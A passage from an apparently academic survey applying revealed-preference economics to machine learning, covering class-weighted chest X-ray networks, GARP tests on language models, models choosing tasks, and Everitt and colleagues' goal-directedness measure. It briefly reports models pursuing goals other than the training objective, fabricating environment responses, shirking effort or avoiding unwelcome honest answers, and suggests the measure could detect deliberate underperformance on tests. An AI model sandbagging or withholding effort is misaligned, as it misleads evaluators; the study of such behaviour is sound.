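The odds corresponding to the best score are the true odds of pneumonia multiplied by the ratio of the weights. For an X-ray with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia, the true odds are 1 to 99. The best score is then 0.023 at a weight of 0.7, 0.083 at 0.9, and 0.5 at 0.99. A doctor who read that last score as a probability would think the chance of pneumonia was 50 percent instead of 1 percent.

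To check whether the networks' scores followed this formula, the researchers sorted the scores at each weight into ten groups and compared each group's average score with the share of its X-rays that showed pneumonia. The scores followed the formula very closely at every weight. They therefore fit the incentives, given what the networks had learned, as the NIAS condition from the experiments on people requires. Averaging across networks probably helped, since single networks of this kind are often overconfident.

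An analyst can also invert the formula, dividing the odds by the ratio of the weights to recover the probabilities. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) proposes this as a simple correction for misleading scores. In the test for a fixed feasible set, the analyst can use it to take what networks learned under one weight and calculate the best scores they could have given under another.

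### Reading the matrix of losses

The table gives the average losses in hundredths. Each row uses one weight to calculate the loss, and each column shows networks trained at one weight.

| Weight used to calculate the loss | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

To get the 1.365 in the bottom left corner, the researchers took the networks trained with a weight of 0.7, recovered their probabilities, converted these into the best scores for a weight of 0.99, and calculated the loss at that weight. Losses can only be meaningfully compared within a row, because changing the weight changes the scale of the loss.

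If training chose the best option from a fixed feasible set, the networks trained at each row's weight would have the lowest loss in that row. In an earlier version of the paper, Caplin and colleagues compare this to a factory that can produce different mixes of two goods. When prices change, the factory switches to another mix but doesn't become worse at producing both. Similarly, a higher pneumonia weight should lead networks to learn whatever is most useful at that weight.

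The networks trained at 0.7 have the lowest loss in every row. Even someone who wanted to minimize the 0.99 loss would have done better to train at 0.7 and convert the scores afterwards. Caplin and colleagues reject a fixed feasible set with p = 0.001, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They calculated the p-value by repeatedly resampling the X-rays but not the training runs, so it doesn't account for any chance variation in training that remained after averaging.

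The differences are very small. In the bottom row, training at 0.7 instead of 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.4 percent. A fairer comparison is with how much the networks learned from the images. A system that ignored the images and gave every X-ray the same score, chosen to minimize the loss, would have a loss of about 1.54 in that row. The networks trained at 0.99 reduced this by 0.170 and those trained at 0.7 by 0.175, so the reduction was about 3 percent larger at the lower weight. That is enough to contradict an exactly fixed feasible set, but a fixed set would still be a good approximation for many purposes.

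### Does costly learning fit any better?

Under costly learning, the networks trained at 0.7 can do best in every row if what they learned was also more costly. The only requirement is that reassigning what the networks learned among the three weights would not reduce the total loss.

The closest case is an exchange between 0.7 and 0.9. In units of 0.00001, it would raise the loss at 0.7 by 2.548 and lower the loss at 0.9 by 2.529. The total would rise by 0.019, so the data pass the test, although the table's figures are rounded too coarsely to show this rise. Every exchange involving 0.99 would raise the total by more than 5 units.

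The margin is too narrow for us to tell from the data whether the condition holds. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the X-rays, it held in 53 percent of the samples, about what we would expect if the true margin were zero. They correctly report that they can't reject costly learning, but failing to reject it is weak evidence for it.

They add that the test was demanding, because the data would have failed if the three sets of predictions had been matched to the three weights in any other order. But this is true of any data that pass without a tie, since only the order with the lowest total loss passes and the other five fail. If the weight had no effect on what the networks learned, the data would still pass one time in six. And since the order of 0.7 and 0.9 is practically a coin toss, the real evidence is that 0.99 is in the right place, which would happen by chance one time in three.

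If we accept costly learning, the same numbers bound its cost. At a weight of 0.9, training missed an improvement of 2.529 units, so learning what the networks learned at 0.7 must have cost at least that much more than learning what they learned at 0.9. At 0.7, training achieved an improvement of 2.548 units, so the extra cost was at most that. Learning what the networks learned at 0.7 cost between about 7 and 12.5 units more than learning what they learned at 0.99.

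Caplin and colleagues call these pseudo-costs, because they may have nothing to do with the time or electricity that training uses. In the first version of the paper (2022), they suggested interpreting them as the resources that different mathematical operations need. In later versions, they say only that training behaves *as if* it had these costs, and in the 2024 version they propose checking whether the costs match running time or energy use.

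### Is the chooser the network or the training procedure?

In the ball-counting experiment, the same 52 people faced every level of pay, whereas each X-ray network was trained with only one weight. The training procedure stayed the same across the three weights, including the code, the images and the starting parameters, so Caplin and colleagues say they are modelling the choices of the training procedure.

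A finished network gives one score to each X-ray and can't use what another network learned. Its feasible set therefore contains only its current policy, which is one of the candidate sets for the CoinRun agent. The experiment shows that the training procedure could have produced a better network, since it did so when the weight was 0.7. It doesn't show that a network trained with a weight of 0.99 could have detected pneumonia better than it did.

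As in the experiments on people, the analyst knows the objective and infers the limits, the reverse of the usual problem. But the known objective is the one used in training, and the trained network may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, instead treat trained networks as the choosers and their goals as unknown. They studied 200 image classifiers from five families, looking for a utility function for each network and a shared cost of learning that would together explain how the networks classified images.

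The networks passed this test by a wide margin, and the fitted model predicted the performance of networks trained under other conditions with more than 94 percent accuracy. But many combinations of utility and cost explain the same decisions equally well. The networks in the main tests also differed in how many passes through the training images (epochs) they had completed. If a network that trained only briefly often mistakes cats for dogs, the model can attribute this to the network placing little value on recognizing cats. We already know a better explanation, which is that its training stopped early. The model may be useful for prediction, but its utilities are not good evidence of a network's preferences.

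The X-ray result matters most for inferring goals when an analyst doesn't know the objective. Suppose the analyst knows that this procedure can produce all three sets of networks, sees that one run produced the 0.99 kind, and assumes that training picks the best option from a fixed set. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the objective can't have been the 0.99 loss, because the 0.7 networks do better on it. The networks that training could reliably produce depended on the objective, so the analyst can't establish the feasible set under one objective and assume it stays the same under another.

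### Training on the right objective and learning less

Developers often put their priorities into the training loss, expecting a system to do best on the objective it was trained for. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the aligned learning premise and tests it on two kinds of network.

This time the X-ray networks had to tell several diseases apart. The researchers used the 91,324 images that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and trained for 40 epochs. In four versions of the experiment, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of each other class. In a fifth, they gave rarer classes more weight. The other application used vision transformers, a more recent kind of network, to sort photographs from two standard collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The researchers gave extra weight to the hardest class in each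 collection, which was cats in the first and maple trees in the second.

They compared each weighted network with one trained on equal weights. After training the equal-weight network, they multiplied its probability for each class by that class's weight and rescaled the results to sum to one. They measured both networks by the weighted loss and by a decision score that gives weighted credit for each image a network classifies correctly. The table shows averages over five runs.

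| Emphasized class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, equal training | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
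| Rarer classes weighted more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Equal training gave a lower average loss every time, even though the weighted networks were trained on that loss. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five equal runs had a lower loss than the best weighted run. A fixed feasible set can't explain this result either.

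The gains in loss range from 1.4 percent for infiltration to 27 percent for cats, but they don't always lead to better decisions. For cats, the decision score rose by only 0.001, because the networks were already nearly perfect. For pneumonia it rose by 6 percent, which could matter in a clinic. (These figures use the best result that each run reached on the test images at any point, which flatters both methods.)

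Autor and colleagues describe the effect in the earlier X-ray experiment as economically small and suggest that the problem gets worse as tasks become more complex. That may be right, but the new experiment also used a larger difference in weights, which could explain some of the larger effect. It compared 99:1 weights with equal weights, whereas the lowest weight in the earlier experiment was 0.7.

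### Weak incentives or an imperfect search

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a network's two tasks, learning what an image shows and then choosing a score. Unequal weights give the right incentive for choosing the score but can weaken the incentive to learn.

Suppose some X-rays have a 50 percent chance of showing pneumonia, and a network could learn a feature that splits them into two equal groups, with chances of 25 and 75 percent. With equal weights, learning the feature would reduce the loss on these X-rays by 19 percent. With 99:1 weights, the best score without the feature is 0.99. Learning the feature would change the score only to about 0.97 for one group and 0.997 for the other, and the loss would fall by 10 percent. The feature is equally informative in both cases, but learning it reduces the loss less when the weights are unequal.

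This explanation works less well for rare diseases. If the X-rays have a 1 percent chance of showing pneumonia and the feature splits them into groups with chances of 0.5 and 1.5 percent, learning it reduces the loss by about 2 percent with equal weights and 5 percent with 99:1 weights. The unequal weights therefore strengthen the incentive to learn the feature, at least when there are only two classes. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen at extreme probabilities. But most chest X-rays are very unlikely to show pneumonia, so weaker incentives may not be the main reason the pneumonia networks learned less. The theory fits the cat photographs better. Cats make up a tenth of that collection, so with 99:1 weights, a network with no information about a photograph should already give "cat" a score of 0.92.

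Another possible explanation is that training is an imperfect search. It takes small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a small batch of images, rather than comparing all possible networks and picking the best. In both X-ray experiments a batch had 16 images, and at a pneumonia rate of 1.27 percent, about four batches in five contain no pneumonia. With 99:1 weights, a single pneumonia image outweighs all the non-pneumonia images in its batch, so a few unusual images can change the network in unhelpful ways. Similarly, unequal weights in regression can make estimates less precise by making them depend heavily on a few observations.

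Autor and colleagues reject the statistical explanation. They argue that if it were correct, equal training would give better results even without adjusting the probabilities afterwards, whereas the unadjusted networks did worse than the weighted ones. This argument isn't convincing, because the weighted loss favors exaggerated scores, so unadjusted probabilities do badly on it however precise they are. The statistical explanation is about how precisely a network estimates the probabilities, and the adjusted results are the right test of that.

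*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that class weights change a network's decisions early in training, but that the effect fades and, for most ratios up to 256:1, eventually disappears. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why this happens in networks that can classify all their training images correctly. Roughly, once a network gets every training image right with high confidence, each image contributes almost nothing to the loss, whatever its weight.

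In the first X-ray experiment, training stopped when the loss on a separate set of images no longer improved. The weights clearly still had an effect at that point, because the scores followed them closely. The pseudo-costs might therefore partly describe the stopping rule. But the stopping rule can't be the whole explanation, because in the later experiment, training always ran for 40 epochs, the best results came within the first ten, and the pneumonia networks with equal weights were ahead at every epoch.

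The same difficulty occurs when developers train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the language model tends to produce. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can then lead to better results. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. Razin, Wang and colleagues explain the slow progress by the objective being nearly flat where training starts, so they don't need to assume that learning has a cost.

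A student can save effort by leaving a question blank, but a training procedure gains nothing by producing a worse network unless a developer has written a penalty for computation into the code. So when a costly-learning model fits a training procedure, it summarizes what training produces under different objectives. The fit isn't evidence that the procedure could have produced a better network but preferred not to.

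To help separate the explanations, researchers could take a network trained at 0.7 and continue training it at 0.99. If it keeps its advantage, it is stable under the 0.99 objective and ordinary training failed to find it. If it gets worse, something about training at 0.99, whether noisy steps or an implicit penalty, is driving networks away from what they have learned.

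## What language models' choices show about their preferences

A trained X-ray network can't choose between networks, so researchers treated its training procedure as the chooser. Researchers can give a language model a new set of options in every prompt, so they can test the finished model much as they would test a person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual approach, which treats the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. Although the prompt determines which answers count as choices, the model may still compare them poorly or pick a task it can't do.

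### A budget of 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to divide 100 points between two goods. Each run had 25 such budgets with different prices, and the researchers did 100 runs for each of four kinds of choice. For each kind, between 81 and 95 of the runs had no GARP violation. The model's average efficiency index was higher than that of 347 people in a parallel experiment. The test also had high power in the usual sense, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

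The researchers then changed how they presented the budgets. In one version they replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit". In another they listed eleven bundles from the budget line.

| Goods | Index, standard wording | Index, reworded prices | Index, eleven listed bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in two uncertain states | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
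| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded budgets contained the same options, so a change in the feasible set can't explain the drop. The model had become worse at comparing the options, perhaps because it now had to divide instead of multiply. With the listed bundles, part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a sensible chooser can violate GARP when only some points on a budget line are available. But people's scores fell less than the model's.

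High scores are also hard to interpret, because a simple fixed rule can produce them. A program that always spends half its points on each good passes GARP at any prices, since someone whose utility is the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. The power calculation doesn't rule out such a rule, because it covers only random choosers.

The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated suggest a rule of this sort. In all four settings the model put a weight of about 0.5 on each good, and its utility curvature parameter was between 0.47 and 0.52. So it apparently had the same preferences between meat and tomatoes as between its own money and a stranger's. With both numbers at 0.5, the best plan is to divide the points in proportion to how many units of each good a point buys. If a point buys three units of one good or one of the other, 75 points go to the first and 25 to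 the second. A program could do this by copying the ratio of two numbers in the prompt, without using any information about what the goods are. The estimates fit this rule well, but they are averages over many runs, so they don't prove that the model followed it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on a 50–50 split, a common phrase in its training text, when the wording was unfamiliar. This can't fully explain the result, because always splitting 50–50 would have scored a perfect 1. The model must have switched between rules or made mistakes.

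### Consistency in later studies

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) asked 39 models to answer five moral questions on a numerical scale, 161 times, with a different constraint on the combined answers each time. Models often make arithmetic errors when they have to satisfy a constraint, so Seror gave them a list of 100 permitted combinations to choose from. The models no longer had to work out which combinations were permitted, but they had to compare a hundred rows of numbers. A list could also omit the combination that a consistent model would have chosen, forcing it to violate GARP, so Seror compared each model with random choosers given the same lists. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of the random choosers, compared with about two expected by chance. The other 32 may have had no stable moral preferences, or may have been unable to compare the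 options.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalizing a model during training when its choices score below 1 on the efficiency index. Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't restrict which objective a model has, and that tests with two goods and few budgets may be too easy. Such training would make the index less useful as evidence, since a model could reduce the penalty by learning a fixed rule.

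A model can also learn the pattern of consistent choice without choosing anything for itself. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) further trained Chronos-2, a network that forecasts time series, on the purchases of 50,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict how 154 real people would divide a budget among three goods. Its error was 31 percent lower than before this training for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over longer horizons, although only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. The network learned how buyers respond to prices, which is no reason to think it wanted the goods. A language model trained on a lot of text about budgeting may answer budget questions in a similar way.

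Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and its variability. Each model had to answer with a single label, with no room to reason first. A "completeness index" measures how likely the answer is to be one of the labels on the menu. This checks that the model stays within the feasible set, but a model can score well without comparing the options.

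For models whose internals are open, the researchers read the score the model gives each label and treat it as a utility. Any model that picks words in the standard way has such scores, so their existence is not evidence of a preference. Consistency across choices is better evidence. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were plainly worse. But moving an option to another position changed the value a model gave it, and adding a plainly worse third option changed how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

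### When the system misreads the menu

These studies all assume that the model considers the menu the experimenter wrote. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop that assumption in *Choice via AI*. In their theory, an AI system that receives a menu S has its own reading of it, I(S), and picks the best option in I(S) according to a fixed ranking. Like a consideration set, I(S) may leave out options from S, but it may also include options that aren't in S. For example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, and the system recommends one from a political science journal.

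The paper's basic assumption is monotonicity. If menu T contains every option in menu S, then I(T), the set of options the system has in mind when choosing from T, contains everything in I(S). Suppose the system picks y from S and a different option x from T. It had y in mind when choosing from S, so it also had y in mind when it picked x from T. It therefore prefers x to y. Choices fit the theory if and only if the preferences inferred this way contain no cycle, a condition the paper calls No Shifted Cycles. The inferences may still leave many pairs unranked.

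A stricter assumption, double monotonicity, adds the converse, that I(S) lies within I(T) only if S lies within T. Kops and Tsakas prove that, under this assumption, the system can misread the options only by consistently relabelling them. In their example, the system ranks x above y above z, but reads x as y, y as z and z as x.

| Menu | The system's reading | Pick | Is the pick on the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
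| x | y | y | No |
| y | z | z | No |
| z | x | x | No |
| x, y | y, z | y | Yes |
| y, z | x, z | x | No |
| x, z | x, y | x | Yes |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x | Yes |

Menus with one option expose the relabelling, and the analyst can then work out the whole ranking. Such menus are useful in experiments because a choice from a single option involves no preference and measures only whether the system has understood the menu.

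Kops and Tsakas guarantee that such a system recommends only feasible options by adding idempotence, which means that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. The system in the example fails because it turns x into y and then y into z. A relabelling passes only if it leaves every option unchanged, so a relabelling system that passes interprets every menu correctly, and its choices satisfy the weak axiom.

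Kops and Tsakas prove that the choices reveal nothing about the system's ranking if the only requirement is that each pick be on the menu, since the system may have read each menu as containing just the option it picked. If the reading is also monotone, the choices reveal the full ranking. The system must read each one-option menu correctly, and monotonicity then implies that it also notices each of those options on longer menus.

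Monotonicity is doubtful for language models, though, because a model that understands two task descriptions might lose track of one of them in a list of a hundred. The theory also covers only misreading, so it doesn't account for cases where a model understands a task, picks it and then does it badly.

### Twenty models choose their work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks, and told them to start on the one they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were three experiments:

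- **Length.** Models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).
- **Questions.** Models chose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions included 180 real ones from the website Quora in nine categories. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then working backwards to a question that would prompt such a text.
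- **Occupations.** Models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from a benchmark called GDPval.

For the questions and occupations, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score βᵢ. The probability that a model picks i when it comes first and j second is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ + α)))

where α measures how much the model favours whatever comes first. The researchers converted the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 200 points means winning 76 percent of the time and a lead of 600 means 97 percent.

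Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points. In a larger set of 514 questions, the researchers estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed.

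| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied chance of beating an otherwise similar question |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Among the occupations, professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate ranked lowest. Models agreed less about occupations than about question categories, with median rank correlations between pairs of models of 0.53 and 0.79 respectively.

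Among tasks with the same length of output, models also chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This gap was larger for models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 for the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 for the nine that don't, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the share of cycles on the questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences become more coherent and stronger as capability rises, and that many of them are hard to explain by what developers trained the models to do.

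### Do the models pick what they do well?

A model might instead pick whichever task it expects to do better. Wang and colleagues don't control for this, because they never measured how well the models did the tasks. They couldn't have measured it for the occupational tasks, since they cut off every answer after 300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Their closest evidence is that, across models, liking for software development tasks correlates at 0.47 with scores on a coding index. That fits the skill explanation, but it doesn't show whether any one model picks the tasks it does best.

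The occupational results are the easiest to explain by skill. Developers train models heavily on code and technical problems, and probably much less on the work of estate agents. The instructions may also have affected the choices, because the model was told that it would receive the files for some tasks later, but also that it should begin work straight away. If real estate tasks depend more on such files, a model might avoid them because it lacked the material it needed to start.

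Skill could also explain why models avoid long tedious tasks. Those tasks have right answers, and the models had instructions not to show their work. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99.5 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of getting 80 of them all right, but only a 45 percent chance with 160. A longer list of metaphors doesn't carry this risk. A model that chose the most work it could do without mistakes would therefore pick short tedious tasks and long creative ones. If this explanation were right in its simplest form, the gap should shrink as models improve, but it grew. The trend isn't conclusive, though, because better models may also be better at foreseeing their mistakes.

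The leisure questions were built from what models write when nobody gives them a subject, so they ask for the kind of text that models produce most readily. They also tend to be open-ended, so it's hard to answer them wrongly, while requests for recommendations may need up-to-date product knowledge that a model lacks. Wang and colleagues' result shows that models don't simply favour the questions people most often need answered, but it can't distinguish enjoying a subject, so to speak, from being fluent in it.

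The aversion to unwelcome truths and obscenity is better evidence of a preference. A model that can explain a concept can presumably also tell someone that their business plan is poor. The researchers held fixed the expertise a question required and how ambiguous it was, so harder subject matter is unlikely to explain an effect of 310 points. Being both honest and tactful may take more skill, and nobody scored the answers for that. Still, these are the best candidates for options that the models could have taken but didn't.

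### Fewer cycles may mean better comparison

The Bradley–Terry model describes a chooser who has fixed preferences but compares options noisily. Its scores depend on the differences in value relative to the noise, so a chooser who cares more can have the same scores as one who compares more accurately.

Suppose a model ranks three tasks A, B and C. It picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C equally often, which implies that it picks A over C 69 percent of the time. If it faces each pair once, its choices form a cycle about 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for pure guessing. Suppose it then compares the same tasks more accurately, so that the first two figures rise to 90 percent and the third to 99. Cycles fall to 2 percent, although its preferences haven't changed. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of preferences by how far these probabilities are from one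 half, so more accurate comparison also raises measured strength. The trends toward fewer cycles and greater strength are therefore not separate evidence for firmer preferences.

Position bias supports the comparison explanation. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the options, a model that always took the first one would produce as many cycles as a model that guessed. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always took the first option on the occupational tasks, with odds of 257 to 1 in its favour. The average bias on these tasks was 417 points for models without reasoning and 101 for models with reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 on the questions. On the occupational tasks it was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

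Some researchers prefer the unfiltered results because a model's choices are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but the cause matters for inferring what it wants, because a model that picks whichever option comes first hasn't revealed conflicting wishes. There is fairly good evidence that more capable models choose more consistently when answering questions, but this doesn't establish that they care more about the outcome.

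### Separating beliefs from preferences in medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a patient and let them diagnose illness, diagnose no illness or defer the decision. All three options are clearly feasible, because a model needs almost no skill to state its choice. It may still lack a good estimate of how likely the patient is to be ill, and the researchers asked for that estimate separately.

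They then worked out how heavily the model must weigh each kind of error. If a model diagnoses illness when it puts the chance at 25 percent, it must treat a missed illness as at least three times as bad as a false alarm. This is the same reasoning as in the two-target example, with the model's stated probability in place of a measured chance of hitting the target.

Across the four model settings tested, the fitted costs and stated probabilities matched 61 to 82 percent of decisions. The costs that models reported when asked directly matched only 24 to 58 percent. Some of the better matches may be easy to achieve, because models in some settings almost always deferred. A very low cost of deferring fits that behaviour, just as a utility function fits a fixed rule for splitting points.

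The most informative test gave models their own earlier probability estimates along with the patient's details. This added no medical information, but the models deferred less, and the fit rose to between 85 and 100 percent. An analyst who had seen only the original decisions would have concluded that the models had very little aversion to deferring. The models may have had difficulty forming a probability and acting on it in one step, or a number in the prompt may change what a model treats as important.

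Supplying the *true* probabilities caused a similar problem. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its beliefs changed and its costs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The models' apparent goals had changed along with their information, so helping a model with one part of a task may not be a reliable way to correct for skill.

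### Matching tasks by success

Researchers could test whether skill explains a model's choice of task by first assigning it each task many times and scoring the results, then letting it choose between tasks at which it succeeds equally often. Suppose a model completes 90 percent of spreadsheet tasks and 60 percent of lease summaries, and picks the spreadsheet task four times out of five. If it still does so when its success rate on both tasks is 75 percent, skill doesn't explain the choice. If it picks each type half the time, skill probably does.

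Researchers could also add the difference in success rates to the Bradley–Terry formula. This works only if success varies within each category. If a model did every spreadsheet task better than every lease summary, researchers couldn't tell from its choices whether it preferred spreadsheets or preferred tasks it does well.

Wang and colleagues released the models' responses to the tedious tasks, and the answers are easy to check, so anyone can find the length at which each model starts making mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes at either length but still avoids the longer list, something other than ability explains the choice, such as the amount of text it would have to write.

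In such experiments, researchers should tell the model the measured success rates, or ask for its own estimates as Yamin and colleagues did, because it acts on the rate it expects. They should show each pair in both orders to remove position bias, and let the model say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their choices and found that the correlation fell to around zero or below when models could abstain, because they abstained so often. None of Wang and colleagues' menus let models abstain.

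A low score on an assigned task can also mean that the model didn't try. If a model puts less effort into lease summaries because it dislikes them, matching tasks by success rate would pair the summaries with spreadsheet tasks that are actually harder for it, which could hide the dislike. Stronger incentives would help show whether this is happening.

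## Measuring how fully a language model uses its capabilities

Researchers know what goal they gave a model, so if they also know how well it could have done, they can measure how far it fell short. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to do this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treating a model's skill as a feasible set. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

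The feasible set is Π_c, which contains every policy with the same relevant capability level c as the model. The score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance in Π_c − random performance)

where each performance is an average reward on the task, and random performance comes from choosing actions at random. A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

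Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can using two blocks from a given set. Random picks average 15 centimetres, and the model measures well enough to average 18. If its towers average 17.25, it achieves 2.25 of the possible 3 centimetres of improvement and scores 2.25/3 = 0.75. If the researchers underestimate its measuring ability and conclude that it could average only 16.8, the same towers score 2.25/1.8 = 1.25. Everitt and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the capabilities have been misjudged. But if the researchers concluded that it could average 17.25, the model would score exactly 1 and look fully goal-directed, so the score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

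If the ceiling is right, a score below 1 means the model passed over a feasible policy that would have served the stated goal better, but it doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring every block carefully.

### Building towers from noisy measurements

The experiments used four tasks with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

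| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that measure its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower of two | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and build the towers move by move | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
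| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two towers | All five |

Models can measure a block as often as they like, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In Plan and Execute, a fifth of the model's actions turn into random ones, and a fifth of the status updates come with an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia.

To find the ceiling for Information Gathering, the researchers first have the model estimate the heights of single blocks, and record its errors. A simulation then adds randomly drawn errors to the true heights in the tower task, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records their combined true height. Suppose three blocks are 9, 8.5 and 8 centimetres tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The estimates are 8.1, 8.6 and 8.3, so it stacks the second and third blocks and gets 16.5 centimetres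 instead of 17.5. The ceiling is the average tower height over 10,000 such runs.

For the planning tasks, the simulation draws the number of arrangements that the model managed to generate and creates that many at random. It evaluates them with the model's typical errors and picks the one that looks best. It then adds the model's typical mistakes in selecting an arrangement and, if the task requires it, in building one.

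The scores are sensitive to small errors in the ceiling. With three blocks, a model that knew every height would average 16.25 centimetres, only 1.25 more than one that picked at random. If a model's towers average 16 centimetres, setting the ceiling 0.25 centimetres too low raises its score from 0.8 to 1.

### What eight models did with the blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses.

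Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that required measuring was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more, and the towers it built were not the best ones.

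A model could score high without performing well. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1 because they built about as well in the full task as in the building subtask. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, except for the Gemini models. In that test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

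Everitt and colleagues also changed the system prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. The researchers report that even the encouraged model performed far below what its capabilities allowed, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the two most goal-directed models overall.

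A commenter on the forum post *GDM paper* concluded instead that these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed, because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored above 95 percent. The commenter thought the measure might be more useful for detecting when a model isn't trying on a test or is deliberately doing badly.

### When the simulated ceiling is wrong

The simulation draws each block's error separately, which can put the ceiling too low. Suppose a model overestimates every block's height by half a centimetre in some runs and underestimates every height by the same amount in others. It always ranks the blocks correctly, but the simulation mixes errors from different runs and often puts two blocks of similar height in the wrong order. The ceiling can also be too high, because the simulation draws from the errors for blocks of every height, and errors are larger for tall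 blocks, which matter most for the tower.

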